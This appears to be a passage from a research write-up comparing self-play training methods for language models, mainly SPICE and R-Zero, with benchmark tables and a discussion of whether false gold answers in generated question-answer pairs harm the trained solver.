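| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Fixed writer, 32 billion parameters | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
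| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

The smaller Qwen3 model gained 9.1 points. In a separate comparison, it scored 43.9 with the corpus and 40.7 without it, so more than half of the improvement over the base model didn't require documents.

The scores also don't reliably show which pairs are more accurate. A writer with 32 billion parameters should make fewer mistakes than one with 4 or 8 billion, yet SPICE's small writers produced better solvers. With both of the 8-billion-parameter models, even R-Zero did better than the large writer, although its pseudo-labels become less accurate with each round. The large writer probably did worse because it never adapted to the solver, which suggests that suitable difficulty can make up for many errors.

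Two other groups have rerun SPICE. Fan and colleagues used their own prompts and corpus, and averaged over nine benchmarks instead of eleven. They also trained the same base models to predict the next token of the documents, with no questions or gold answers. The averages below for this next-token training are recalculated from its mathematics and general reasoning scores.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion |
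|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Next-token prediction on the documents | 48.9 | 52.2 |
| SPICE | 50.2 | 53.9 |

SPICE gained 8.3 points with the smaller model, which roughly confirms the original result, but just reading the documents gained 7.0. The question-answer pairs added at most a couple of points to that, and any harm from false gold answers would have to show up within this small difference.

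The second rerun, in *CasePlay*, gained only 0.6 points on medical benchmarks, while R-Zero lost 0.7. The starting point probably explains much of the contrast with the 8.3-point gain. Before self-play, the researchers had fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model on a small set of worked examples, which raised its average from 41.0 to 63.1. A base model without this preparation can gain a lot just by learning to follow instructions and finish its answers properly. Medicine may also be harder to learn from generated questions, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

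Zhu and Kang's model was trained entirely on false answers, yet it scored slightly above its base model with one attempt per problem. A gain over the base model can therefore occur at any error rate in the training pairs.

Benchmarks may also miss the harm that faulty pairs do. A solver that learns from an outdated page that there are nine planets will score no lower on MATH-500. To detect this, developers could save the pairs that an audit finds faulty and ask the solver those questions before and after training. A rise in the share of responses that match the false answers would be direct evidence of harm.

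Measuring how much faulty answers reduce a model's general ability requires two training runs on the same questions, one with the original gold answers and one with corrected answers. Zhu and Kang made this comparison for database queries, but nobody has published one for SPICE's pairs. CasePlay's matched sets come close, but they differ in the quality of the questions, not in whether the answers are true.
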